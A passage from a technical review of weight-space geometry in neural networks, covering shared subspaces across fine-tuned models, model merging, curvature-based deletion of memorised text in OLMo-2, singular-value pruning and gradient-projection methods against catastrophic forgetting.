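In the one-sided version, the mean is a single row, so subtracting it leaves the pretrained matrix in the data. If fine-tuning moved each model by a tenth of the length of its pretrained weights, in a direction unrelated to any other model's, the pretrained matrix would still make up 100/101, or 99%, of the squared length in the stack. The top directions would then be mostly those of the pretrained matrix. A matrix rebuilt from 16 directions in this way also has a rank of at most 17. It would be surprising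 if a vision transformer lost only 0.3 points with such matrices, so the two-sided version seems more likely to explain that score.

Readers on the forum Hacker News objected to the word "universal" within hours. A user called modeless wrote that the 500 vision transformers were fine-tuned copies of one base model, so the subspace was universal only to that base. Another, inciampati, compared the result to the genetic similarity humans have because of shared ancestry. According to the paper, the vision transformers varied in their data, losses, optimizers and initialisation, and the team did not filter them.

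The paper's collection of 177 GPT-2 models is unfiltered, but it may not be diverse. More than 110 of the models come from a single uploader, and their names combine the same 16 or so software projects. These models alone could produce a few dominant directions.

Independently trained transformers would be harder to compare. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes a network's weight matrices but not the function it computes. *Git Re-Basin* (2023) notes that only the random seed determines which of these equivalent arrangements training reaches. Two networks could therefore have the same skills and still show little overlap until someone matches up their neurons. Kaushik's method doesn't match neurons, so it works best where models inherit the same arrangement from a common ancestor or where the architecture fixes one.

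Models trained from the same base model keep traces of it through a lot of further training. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) identified a shared base model from the singular values of the weights, even after several kinds of post-training, including reinforcement learning. But finer measures of subspace alignment changed with the amount of training data and the algorithm.

Fine-tuned models may share more than their starting point. *The Reference Matters* (2026), which studies how to predict a model's properties from its weights, splits the average of many fine-tuned models into the pretrained weights, an additional shared component and an average remainder. For three families of vision models, this average was a better initial reference point than the pretrained weights alone. The additional shared component could reflect something useful that all the models learned, or just similar training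 recipes.

### Adapters, seeds and inputs

LoRA adapters leave out the pretrained matrix, so it can't dominate the comparison. But they can still share a starting point if their A matrices begin with the same random values. Du, He and Feng (2026), in *What Should Federated LoRA Share?*, tested the effect of this by training adapters for the language model RoBERTa on separate portions of a dataset. When all the adapters began with the same A, the trained A matrices spanned similar subspaces. When the starting values were independent, the similarity fell nearly to chance. In both cases A stayed close to its starting values, and the learned changes were only weakly aligned.

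A shared random seed may explain part of the Mistral result. Training scripts often fix the seed, and if these did, all 500 A matrices in a layer began with the same 16 rows. Those 16 directions would describe the matrices well even if the adapters had learned nothing in common. The seed can't be the whole explanation, because B starts at zero whatever the seed. A shared starting A would also be visible in a handful of adapters, but the scores kept improving as the collection grew to several hundred.

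Du and colleagues found some agreement even between adapters trained from independent starting values when they weighted each adapter's weight change by how strongly the layer's inputs extend in each direction. Suppose, for example, that one adapter responds to the input pattern (0.3, 1) and another to (0.3, −1). The cosine between these patterns is about −0.83, so they look nearly opposite. If typical inputs are ten times as large along the first axis as along the second, the weighted patterns are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The two adapters therefore mostly act alike on real inputs. The share of variance in the weights is a poor guide to function, since a small component can have a large effect.

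With this weighting, the leading directions of independently started adapters aligned strongly, but the other directions of the rank-8 adapters aligned much less. Part of the agreement presumably comes from the inputs. To separate the effect of the inputs from that of the task, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2 adapters to judge either the sentiment or the tense of film and product reviews. Adapters trained on the same task with different kinds of review agreed more than adapters trained on different tasks with the same kind of review. The direction was similar for both tasks in some early layers but differed more in deeper layers. Some of the agreement therefore seems to be learned, but this part is small and partly specific to the task.

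Even closely related tasks can produce very different weight changes. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) compared the product BA for adapters trained separately on two sets of school mathematics problems and found a cosine close to zero. This doesn't refute Kaushik's result, because perpendicular weight changes can still lie in a common subspace. But the method in *Pin Once, Swap Light* needed a training penalty to make the adapters converge on a shared subspace.

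Nobody seems to have replicated the full study independently. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI systems should learn to generate the weights of other networks, cites the result as promising but "still preliminary". *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) builds on a narrower hypothesis, that adapters of one pretrained model share a subspace when their tasks and types of data are similar. The evidence supports this hypothesis better than the universal one.

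### Networks trained from scratch

The strongest evidence against a common starting point comes from nine ResNet-50 image networks that began with independent random weights. Their training data ranged from everyday photographs to medical scans, faces and house numbers. For five of the nine, Kaushik and colleagues found the shared directions from the other eight networks and used them to rebuild the ninth. Average accuracy depended on how much variance they kept:

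| Variance kept | Accuracy (original 81.00%) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% |

Including the ninth network in the analysis raised accuracy at 80% variance only from 77.91% to 78.26%. The directions therefore also work for networks that were not used to find them.

These directions describe only individual kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer passes over an image. Most of ResNet-50's kernels are either 3-by-3 grids or single numbers. The team treated each kernel as a separate vector, so a 3-by-3 kernel has nine dimensions, and any collection of them needs at most nine directions. About two thirds of the 52 layers in the comparison have single-number kernels, which have only one direction and leave nothing to compress.

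This procedure avoids having to match neurons, because the top left corner of a kernel means the same thing in every network. But it leaves out most of how networks differ, which is in how strongly each channel affects every other channel. That information stays in the coefficients. A related test still had 2.1 million coefficients at 80% variance. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3-by-3 kernels, so the method kept one or two directions per kernel on average.

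A Hacker News user called augment_me attributed the result to the constraints of convolution rather than to a general law of learning, arguing that natural images vary smoothly and that useful kernels often have simple shapes, such as blurs and edges. Rebuilding the networks from a fixed set of smooth patterns, not fitted to trained models, could test this explanation. If those patterns worked as well as the shared directions, the shared directions would reflect the form of the kernels and the statistics of images.

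The paper also tests 20 small networks without convolutions, each trained from scratch to generate points on a single three-dimensional shape. Rebuilding the networks from directions that account for 95% of the variance increased their average distance from the true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087. The results varied widely, so the method probably worked for many shapes and failed badly for a few. One can't conclude that these networks share a small subspace without knowing how many directions it took to reach 95%.

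Kaushik and colleagues call their theoretical analysis "conditional" and say that it does not prove that a small shared subspace exists. They prove that if tasks have a dominant shared subspace, an estimate from T tasks gets closer to it as T grows. Part of the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so four times as many models would halve that part. The error bound also depends on a clear gap between the last direction kept and the first one discarded, and Thomas found no such gap in the gradients of language models. A second theorem covers independently trained networks, but it assumes that training picks out the top directions of each layer's inputs. If so, the networks' directions match because their data have similar statistics.

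### Task vectors and merged models

A task vector is the difference between a model's fine-tuned and pretrained weights. Subtracting the pretrained weights removes the models' common starting point, so any overlap between task vectors must come from fine-tuning. Task vectors are also the basis of model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds up the task vectors, scales the sum and adds it to the pretrained weights.

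In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) compared vision transformers fine-tuned on up to 20 image tasks. The task vectors, which are the weight changes from fine-tuning, were typically close to perpendicular, but their subspaces overlapped. Between 75% and 87% of each task vector's length (56–76% of its squared length) lay in the main subspace of their sum. Some of this overlap is automatic because the sum includes each task vector. Tasks with a larger share in that subspace gained more from merging, with a correlation of 0.88, while the cosine similarity between task vectors showed no clear relationship with the gain. Datasets of digits and traffic signs formed one group with high overlap, and two sets of satellite images formed another.

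The researchers then changed the relative strength of the directions. They computed the singular value decomposition of the summed weight changes and replaced every singular value with the average. In a second version, they also swapped the weakest directions of the sum for directions specific to single tasks. Average accuracies for one vision transformer were:

| Model | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
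|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 55.3% | 61.3% | 59.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 75.4% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Equal singular values | 90.6% | 84.8% | 79.6% |
| Equal singular values with task-specific directions | 91.1% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.2% |

Weakening the dominant directions relative to the rest raised accuracy by about 14 or 15 points. Those directions are strong because contributions from similar tasks add up along them, like the identical tokens in the earlier gradient example, leaving other tasks underrepresented. The first few directions alone still brought quick gains on the digit and satellite tasks, while the weakest contributed almost nothing. *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) similarly reports that strengthening the smaller singular values of merged task vectors improves the result.

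Marczak and colleagues call the directions of the sum "common", and a 768-by-768 matrix has up to 768 of them. Their best setting for 20 tasks kept 80%, or about 614, and anything from 50% to 90% did almost as well, so the common part is much larger than a 16-dimensional subspace. A direction can also count as common even if only one task uses it, because that task contributes to the sum.

A stricter definition counts a direction as common only if all tasks use it to a similar extent. Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, find one set of directions for all tasks in a layer, measure how far each task's weight change extends along each direction, and compute the standard deviation across tasks. Most directions had a low standard deviation, but the 10% with the highest values, where one or a few tasks dominate, held 53% of the energy in an example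 layer of a Llama language model and 77% in one from a vision transformer. If the dominant directions of fine-tuning held general skill, we would expect all tasks to use them to a similar extent.

That result needs some caution, because strong directions can have a high standard deviation just from their size. Values of 10 and 12 on two tasks have ten times the standard deviation of values of 1 and 1.2, although the relative imbalance is the same. The method has an alternative score that corrects for this, and the concentration could look weaker with it.

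Wang and colleagues then applied existing merging methods to the common part alone and added the task-dominated part separately, with its own scale. This improved results for 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method. The largest gain, for a RoBERTa model, was 22.5 points on a scale where 100 is the performance of separate fine-tuned models. Gains on Llama and Gemma language models were at most 4.3 points. Separating the two parts is therefore useful mainly where simple merging works badly. Choosing directions by their weight energy may not be ideal. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) instead ranks them by how much they change the model's activations, for the same reason that Du's team weighted its adapters by their inputs.

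Kaushik's team also reports that its merging method kept 83.5% of the accuracy of separate models on eight image tasks, compared with 61–68% for six other methods. The other methods produce a single model, but this one stores separate coefficients for each task and uses the matching set for each test, so it is better seen as compressing eight models than as merging them.

### General skill, ancestry or architecture

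The shared directions seem to have different causes in different collections. In the fine-tuned transformers, the common starting point probably explains most of the agreement. In the ResNets, the likely cause is the combination of small kernels and the statistics of images. In the adapters, the inputs to each layer probably matter most, possibly along with a shared random seed. Some evidence suggests that a small part of what the adapters share is learned.

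None of these comparisons shows where general skill is stored. Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had most of their general ability before fine-tuning, so that ability lies mainly in the pretrained weights they all started from. Task vectors subtract those weights, and principal component analysis either moves them into the mean or mixes them with everything else.

A better test of universality would be to train many transformers from independent random weights on different data, match up their neurons, and check whether their subspaces overlap more than expected by chance. Even then, the models could share a direction just because all their training data contain the same punctuation.

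## Experiments that delete weight directions from a trained model

Deleting weight directions from a trained model can show what that model depends on, which comparing models can't do. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, deleted low-curvature directions from a language model. The model lost nearly all its memorised passages and much of its arithmetic, but its logical reasoning barely changed.

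### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

The two small tables from which the team estimates curvature come from a method called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. The matrices in this experiment have about 45 million weights each, and the two tables for one matrix have 138 million entries together, compared with 2 × 10¹⁵ for its Hessian. For a weight matrix W, the edit works as follows:

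1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record each token's input activation *a* and output gradient δ.
2. Average *aa*ᵀ over all tokens to get a table A, and δδᵀ to get a table G.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of both tables. Each eigenvector *v*ⱼ of A is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue μⱼ is the mean squared size of the inputs along it. Each eigenvector *u*ᵢ of G is an output-gradient pattern with eigenvalue λᵢ.
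4. Pair every output pattern with every input pattern. The estimated curvature of the weight direction *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ.
5. Write W as a sum of these directions, each with a coefficient Cᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀW*v*ⱼ. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they hold a chosen share of the total, and set all other coefficients to zero.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for the output gradients and 9 and 1 for the inputs. The four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The first pair alone holds 72%, so a threshold of 60% would delete the other three.

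K-FAC is an approximation because multiplying two separate averages is exact only if the inputs and the output gradients are statistically unrelated. The backward pass in step 1 starts from a token drawn from the model's predictions instead of the real next token, so the average squared gradient equals the Fisher information, a standard substitute for the Hessian with this kind of loss. This measure can identify a weight that training has already fitted, even though the weight's average gradient is zero, because the gradients for single tokens still vary around zero.

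### What the language model lost

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues searched that data for passages in which the model, given 64 tokens, reproduces the next 48 exactly. They used half of these passages to choose the layers and the threshold, and the other half for testing. With the best setting, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature in each.

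Exact recitation of the test passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which played no part in choosing the settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which means that the model gave the correct next token a probability about 17% lower on average. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
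|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | Trivia with the relevant Wikipedia page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | Trivia without the page: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | School-level word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

In one of the word problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly calculated that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. It then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, while the original model wrote 260. This is only one example, and other answers changed more, but the benchmark scores show a similar split. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the mathematics score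 fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Fragility alone can't explain the loss of arithmetic. One wrong digit spoils an answer, but if that were the only cause, any edit that does similar damage to general text should harm arithmetic about as much. Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of memorised text which individual weights to switch off. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.59, yet the model still solved 61.0% of the word problems. The team suggests that arithmetic relies on narrowly used directions, either because the model has memorised many sums or because it has precise machinery for them.

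Less common facts also seem to be affected more. The edited model still knew the largest cities of countries about as well as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The team ranked these fact types by a measure that only roughly follows their frequency in the training data.

The scores for logical reasoning can be misleading because some of the tests are easy to pass by guessing. In a test of formal fallacies, the model had to judge whether arguments were valid or invalid, so guessing would score about 50%. Its score fell from 54% to 52%, which means it kept 96% of its score but only half of its margin over guessing. Most of these tests have 250 questions, so the gain on Boolean expressions amounts to only 12 more correct answers. Reasoning seems to have suffered much less than recall, but it may still have been harmed.

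### The same edit in a vision model

Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels, which the model could only memorise. They then edited the MLP matrices in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

The network's agreement with the random labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a network trained without random labels reached 77.2%. The network had evidently learned features that could classify most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised answers had overridden them.

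### Why averaging brings out shared directions

The success of the edit is compatible with earlier work that linked memorisation to high curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured curvature around single training examples and used high values as a sign of memorisation, whereas K-FAC averages over a whole dataset.

Take 1,000 examples. Each example's gradient has a component of size 1 along a direction that all examples share, and a component of size 3 along a private direction that no other example uses. The signs are random and independent. For any single example, the private direction is the steeper one, with a squared gradient of 9 compared with 1. The average over all examples looks very different:

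- Along the shared direction, every example contributes 1, so the average is 1.
- Along each private direction, one example contributes 9 and the other 999 contribute nothing, so the average is 0.009.

The shared direction is now about 111 times as steep as any private one. But the private directions together hold 1,000 × 0.009 = 9 of the total energy of 10, or 90%. A dominant direction is therefore one that many examples use, and it doesn't have to hold most of the energy or matter most to any particular example.

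This also explains why facts and sums fall between reasoning and recitation. If a direction's component had size 3 in the examples that use it and zero in the rest, its average squared value would be 0.9 for a direction used by one example in ten and 0.09 for one used by one in a hundred. Frequently used facts would then survive an edit that deletes rarely used ones.

Confidence may also lower the curvature of memorised text, though this is an inference from the formula and the experiments did not test it. If the model gives a token a probability of *p*, the mean squared gradient for that token's logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A model is nearly certain of each next token in a passage it has memorised, so these passages contribute little to G, however widely the model uses the directions involved. To separate the two effects, researchers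 could compare memorised passages with ordinary text that the model predicts equally confidently.

### How many components the edit keeps

Merullo and colleagues do not report how many pairs the 60% threshold keeps, and the number could be large. In the worked case, the shared direction holds only 10% of the curvature, so the edit would also have to keep 556 of the 1,000 private directions to reach 60%.

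The edited matrices reportedly keep their full rank, which sets a minimum on the number of pairs the edit keeps. Each matrix has 11,008 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so it has 45.1 million pairs of input and output patterns and a full rank of 4,096. For full rank, each of the 4,096 input patterns needs a different output pattern among the kept pairs. The edit keeps pairs in order of curvature, so every output pattern kept with a weak input pattern is also kept with all the stronger ones. The weakest input pattern therefore needs at least one output pattern, the second weakest at least two, and so on up to 4,096. The minimum is 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million pairs, which is 19% of the pairs in the matrix.

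However, the remark about rank may be imprecise. Activations in language models tend to concentrate in a few directions, and if this concentration is strong in these layers, far fewer pairs could account for 60% of the curvature. With 100,000 pairs, the rank would be at most 446. The code is public, so the pairs would be easy to count.

The edit also changed only six matrices, which hold just under 4% of the model's weights. The other 29 layers kept all their components. The experiment therefore shows that the model can reason without the low-curvature part of three layers, but not that a model could reason with only the high-curvature part of every layer.

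### Steep directions and further learning

In the training experiments by Song and colleagues, networks learned almost entirely outside the steepest directions. In the deletion experiments, a model keeps its general abilities when the steeper directions remain. These results can both be true if the directions that matter most to a trained model can differ from those in which it still has the most to learn.

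The likely explanation is that training has already fitted the steep directions, so moving further along them brings no gain, but disturbing them does a lot of damage. In the worked case, the 1,000 gradients are all 1 or −1 along the shared direction and nearly cancel, so their average has a typical squared size of 0.001. The average gradient has size 3/1,000 along each private direction, and the squares over all 1,000 directions add up to 0.009. About 90% of the average gradient's energy is therefore outside the shared direction, even though that direction is by far the steepest. Earlier in training, before the network had fitted the shared pattern, the signs would mostly have agreed, and over 99% of the energy would have been along the shared direction.

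This reconciliation is an inference, since nobody seems to have run both experiments on the same network. The two sets of steep directions also differ greatly in size. Song's team counted ten for a whole network, while the K-FAC edit may keep millions in a single matrix, so much of what Song calls the bulk could be among the directions that Merullo's edit keeps. A direct test would be to delete the ten steepest directions from Song's trained networks and measure how much accuracy is lost.

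### Exact curvature in small networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Their networks were small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly, without K-FAC. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, until it classified every training image correctly. They then kept only the top directions of one layer at a time.

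With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, which has 432 weights, accuracy on the photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, the top 5% of directions held nearly all the information the network needed, but they were equally useful for the photographs and the noise images, so no cutoff in that layer separated the two kinds of image.

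Bernstein and colleagues also measured how widely the images use each direction. If *c*ᵢ is the contribution of image *i* to the curvature along a direction, the participation ratio over *n* images is

(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*c*₁² + … + *c*ₙ²))

In the worked example, this is 1 for the shared direction and 1/1,000 for each private one. In the first layer of the ResNet, it fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. The photographs contributed mainly to the steep directions and the noise images to the flat ones, as expected from the averaging argument.

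When the team gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, the mislabelled photographs did not follow this pattern. They contributed to steep and flat directions in the same proportion as the correctly labelled ones. The team could still separate the two groups in some layers, but this worked better when they computed the curvature from correctly labelled images alone. When they edited all layers together, the separation was clear if they used only correctly labelled images and failed if they used the full training set. Which directions are dominant therefore depends on the data used to measure them, so researchers who want to preserve certain abilities have to include data that requires those abilities.

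The private directions of different noise images apparently partly overlap. When the team deleted the top nine directions for a single noise image, accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6% on average, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%.

The same study tested a three-block transformer on sequences of simple regression problems. During training, the network first learned to solve new problems, then got worse at them as it memorised the training problems. Keeping only the top directions in the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new problems. In every other layer, the same edit made the network worse on both training and new problems. High curvature therefore does not identify useful weights in every layer, even in a network this small.

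A linear model in the paper shows both how deletion can improve accuracy and why it costs weak skills. Each of *n* training examples has *r* informative features and *d* random numbers that act like a barcode. In a finite dataset, the errors in the labels happen to correlate with the barcodes, so the fitted model uses them. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

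label noise × *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

With *n* − *r* = 1,000 and *d* = 250, the gain is 250/749, or about a third of the variance of the label noise. But the editor has to identify the barcode from the data. If the barcode numbers have a variance of 1, a useful feature can be distinguished from them only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(*d*/(*n* − *r*)), which is 1.5 here. A weaker feature mixes with the barcode directions, so deleting them also removes part of the feature. The same may happen to rare facts in a language model.

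There seems to be no independent replication on a large language model. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an individual's reproduction project for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, lists the original results as targets but reports none of its own. It does propose a useful change, which is to rank components by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead of λᵢμⱼ alone, because deleting a component moves the weights by Cᵢⱼ and raises the loss by roughly ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Deleting a steep direction can therefore have almost no effect on the loss if the trained matrix has little weight along it. *EigenDamage* (2019) had already combined the K-FAC directions with Hessian-based pruning criteria to shrink networks.

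### Deleting singular directions

Singular value decomposition offers a simpler way to choose what to delete. It needs no data, because the singular values depend only on the weights. Merullo and colleagues tried it as a comparison, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it did about as well as K-FAC:

| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
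| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

In the main language-model experiment, choosing directions by the size of the weights gave nearly the same result as choosing them with K-FAC, so the experiment doesn't show that curvature is what matters. The team thinks the results are similar because a trained matrix tends to respond most strongly to the most common input patterns, so its large singular directions roughly match the high-curvature ones. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the 1-billion-parameter model (27.7% compared with 39.6%) and in the vision transformer.

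The best-known earlier experiment of this kind is LASER, by Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*. They kept only the largest singular directions of one weight matrix at a time in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This hurt performance in early layers. In the MLP matrices of later layers, it could raise accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%, while perplexity on the training data rose only from 4.8 to 5.0. Most of the improvement was on facts that are rare in the training data, the kind that Merullo's edit damaged most.

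On the questions LASER fixed, the original model had mostly answered with very common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the matrix's directions with small singular values, it produced such words or a wrong answer of the right type. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) cautions that such deletions may help by suppressing competing answers, so an improvement doesn't show that reasoning lies in the large directions. LASER searches for the matrix and cutoff that help most on a given task, whereas Merullo's team looked for settings that suppress recitation, so the two edits could easily remove different things. A later version of LASER, *Compress to Impress* (2025), shortens the search by using gradients on 100 examples to choose the matrices.

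Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M by size into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage for every matrix type. In some of the MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle.

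Small singular values can matter because the output along a direction is the singular value times the size of the input along it. A singular value of 0.1 and an input of 50 give an output of 5, which is larger than the output of 2 from a singular value of 2 and an input of 1. Staats and colleagues found that the smallest singular directions in these matrices line up with main directions of the input activations.

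They then tested BERT, an older language model, on yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but deleting them after fine-tuning sharply reduced it. Deleting the largest tenth brought accuracy close to guessing in both cases. The model didn't need the directions with the smallest singular values to learn the task, since training could work around their absence, but it came to depend on them when they were present during fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues warn that deleting small singular values could likewise undo a model's safety training, though they did not test this.

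So the large singular directions are essential, but a tenth of Pythia-410M's directions is about 100 per matrix in every layer. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a smaller number, concluding that general abilities are highly concentrated in the dominant singular directions. Its evidence is that a model keeps about 62.6% of its performance on four language tasks with only the top directions, whose singular values make up 5% of the total. At least three of these tasks have just two possible answers. If the scores are plain accuracies, a model that originally scored 80% on such a task would keep 62.5% of its performance by guessing at random. The result could therefore come from a model that has lost nearly all its skill.

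Compression research also suggests that facts are lost more easily than broader abilities. *Beyond Variance* (2026) reports that compressing a language model by singular values preserves its grammar but loses facts. Choosing the directions by Fisher information instead raised the score on a factual recall test from 42.8% to 50.4%, and on a reasoning benchmark from 41.2% to 45.5%.

### Deleting narrow components

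If directions are dominant because they are widely used, deleting a rarely used one should remove something specific. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) found rank-one components in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small that were active only on parts of the name "Kobe Bryant". Suppressing a single one of them made the model much less likely to connect him with basketball and had little effect on other inputs. The test covered only two athletes. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, similarly removed memorised sequences from Pythia models by changing a small set of influential parameters. They found the lower layers most involved in memorisation, whereas Merullo's edit of OLMo-2 worked best in late layers, so which layers matter most may depend on the model or the method.

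*SCALPEL* instead trains a low-rank edit to remove one chosen ability from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This worked fairly cleanly for translation, lowering the score from 82.5% to 57.5% while perplexity stayed at about 11. Targeting the broader ability to generate language lowered its score from 100% to 77.8% but raised perplexity from 11 to 51. Targeting language understanding lowered its score only from 100% to 96.7%. Broad abilities may be harder to remove because many directions support them. However, the training also penalised worse performance on ordinary text, which would protect language understanding wherever the model stores it.

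## Experiments on catastrophic forgetting

Deleting a direction is a more drastic change than ordinary fine-tuning, which moves the weights a little along many directions at once and often makes older abilities worse. Methods that avoid changing the weights along the directions these abilities seem to depend on reduce forgetting, but they may have to protect thousands of directions per matrix, and they can stop the model from learning things that require those directions.

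### How a step for one task damages another

Suppose a network has finished training on task A, and training on task B then moves its weights by *d*. A's loss changes by roughly

L_A(θ + *d*) − L_A(θ) ≈ *g* · *d* + ½ *d*ᵀH*d*

where *g* and H are A's gradient and Hessian. At a minimum of A's loss, *g* is zero and only the second term remains. Along the Hessian's main directions, this term is ½(λ₁*d*₁² + λ₂*d*₂² + …), where λᵢ is the curvature and *d*ᵢ the distance moved. Training on B therefore harms A only if it moves the weights along directions in which A's loss curves.

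Suppose a network has two weights, task A's loss has curvature 100 along *x* and 1 along *y*, and the training step for task B is 0.1 along each. A's loss then rises by ½(100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.505. Removing the *x* part of the step reduces this rise to 0.005, but also removes any improvement on B along *x*. If both directions improve B equally, doubling the step along *y* makes up for this and raises A's loss by only 0.02. If B's loss depends on *x* alone, the network can't improve on B without harming A.

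Moving along flat directions can also raise A's loss substantially if there are enough of them. With 10,000 directions of curvature 1 and a step of 0.1 along each, A's loss rises by 50, about a hundred times the increase from the steep direction. Protecting the steepest directions is therefore enough to prevent forgetting only if training does not move far along the rest.

A pretrained language model is not at an exact minimum for any single ability, so the first term matters too. The projection that Sun and colleagues use in safety training controls only that term.

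### Orthogonal gradient methods

Because the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes on what a model has already learned, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, used the gradient of the network's output instead. For the earlier one-weight model, which computes *wx*, this gradient is *x*, so it still marks the weight as important after training. Their method:

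1. takes a sample of task A's examples after training on A, and computes how the logit of the correct class changes with every weight;
2. turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors;
3. subtracts from each of B's gradients the part that lies along these vectors, and steps along the remainder.

For small steps, the network's outputs on the sampled examples from task A barely change, but learning on task B slows. If the projection removes 30% of the squared norm of task B's gradient, each step's first-order improvement on B also falls by 30%.

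The team trained a small network on five versions of the MNIST digits in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled differently. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 60.6% with plain gradient descent and 79.5% with the orthogonal method. Training on all five tasks together gave 93.2%, so the method closed more than half of the gap between plain gradient descent and joint training. Accuracy on the newest task was 92.4% with or without the method. Some of the remaining drop in accuracy on the first task probably occurred because the stored gradients describe the network as it was after that task and become outdated as the weights change.

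Each stored gradient contains one number per weight. The team kept 200 gradients per task, which would mean 1.4 trillion numbers per task for a 7-billion-parameter language model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the computation for each update grows in the same way.

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, needed far less memory because they stored input patterns instead. As the first section explained, the rows of a layer's gradient lie in the space that its inputs span. Let the columns of M be the main directions of task A's inputs to a layer. The method replaces B's gradient G by

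G − GMMᵀ

If an input *a* lies in the span of M, the resulting weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW*a* = 0, so the layer's output for that input stays the same, however large the step. If this holds in every layer, the network's output also stays the same. In practice, M holds only enough directions to capture a set share of the inputs' energy, so the protection is approximate. After each task, the method adds any new input directions to M. On sequences of image-classification tasks, it performed about as well as the best competing methods, or better.

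Protecting 1,000 input directions in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix rules out about 4.1 million independent weight changes (1,000 × 4,096), or roughly a quarter of the total. The method also protects common input patterns whether or not any skill depends on them. Two tasks in the same language presumably share most of these patterns, so fully protecting the first task's patterns could block many of the weight changes the second needs.

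### When tasks need the same directions

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) brought the idea to language models with a method called O-LoRA. It trains a new LoRA adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones, and keeps the new adapter's directions perpendicular to theirs. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the penalty for an earlier task *i* and the current task *t* as ‖B*ᵢ*ᵀB*ₜ*‖², which is zero when the two adapters change the layer's output in perpendicular directions.

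This protects earlier tasks less than Saha's method does. The new adapter adds *B*ₜ*A*ₜ*a* to the layer's output. This term can be large for inputs from earlier tasks, and it changes what later layers receive. The penalty also covers only earlier adapters, so it doesn't protect abilities from pretraining.

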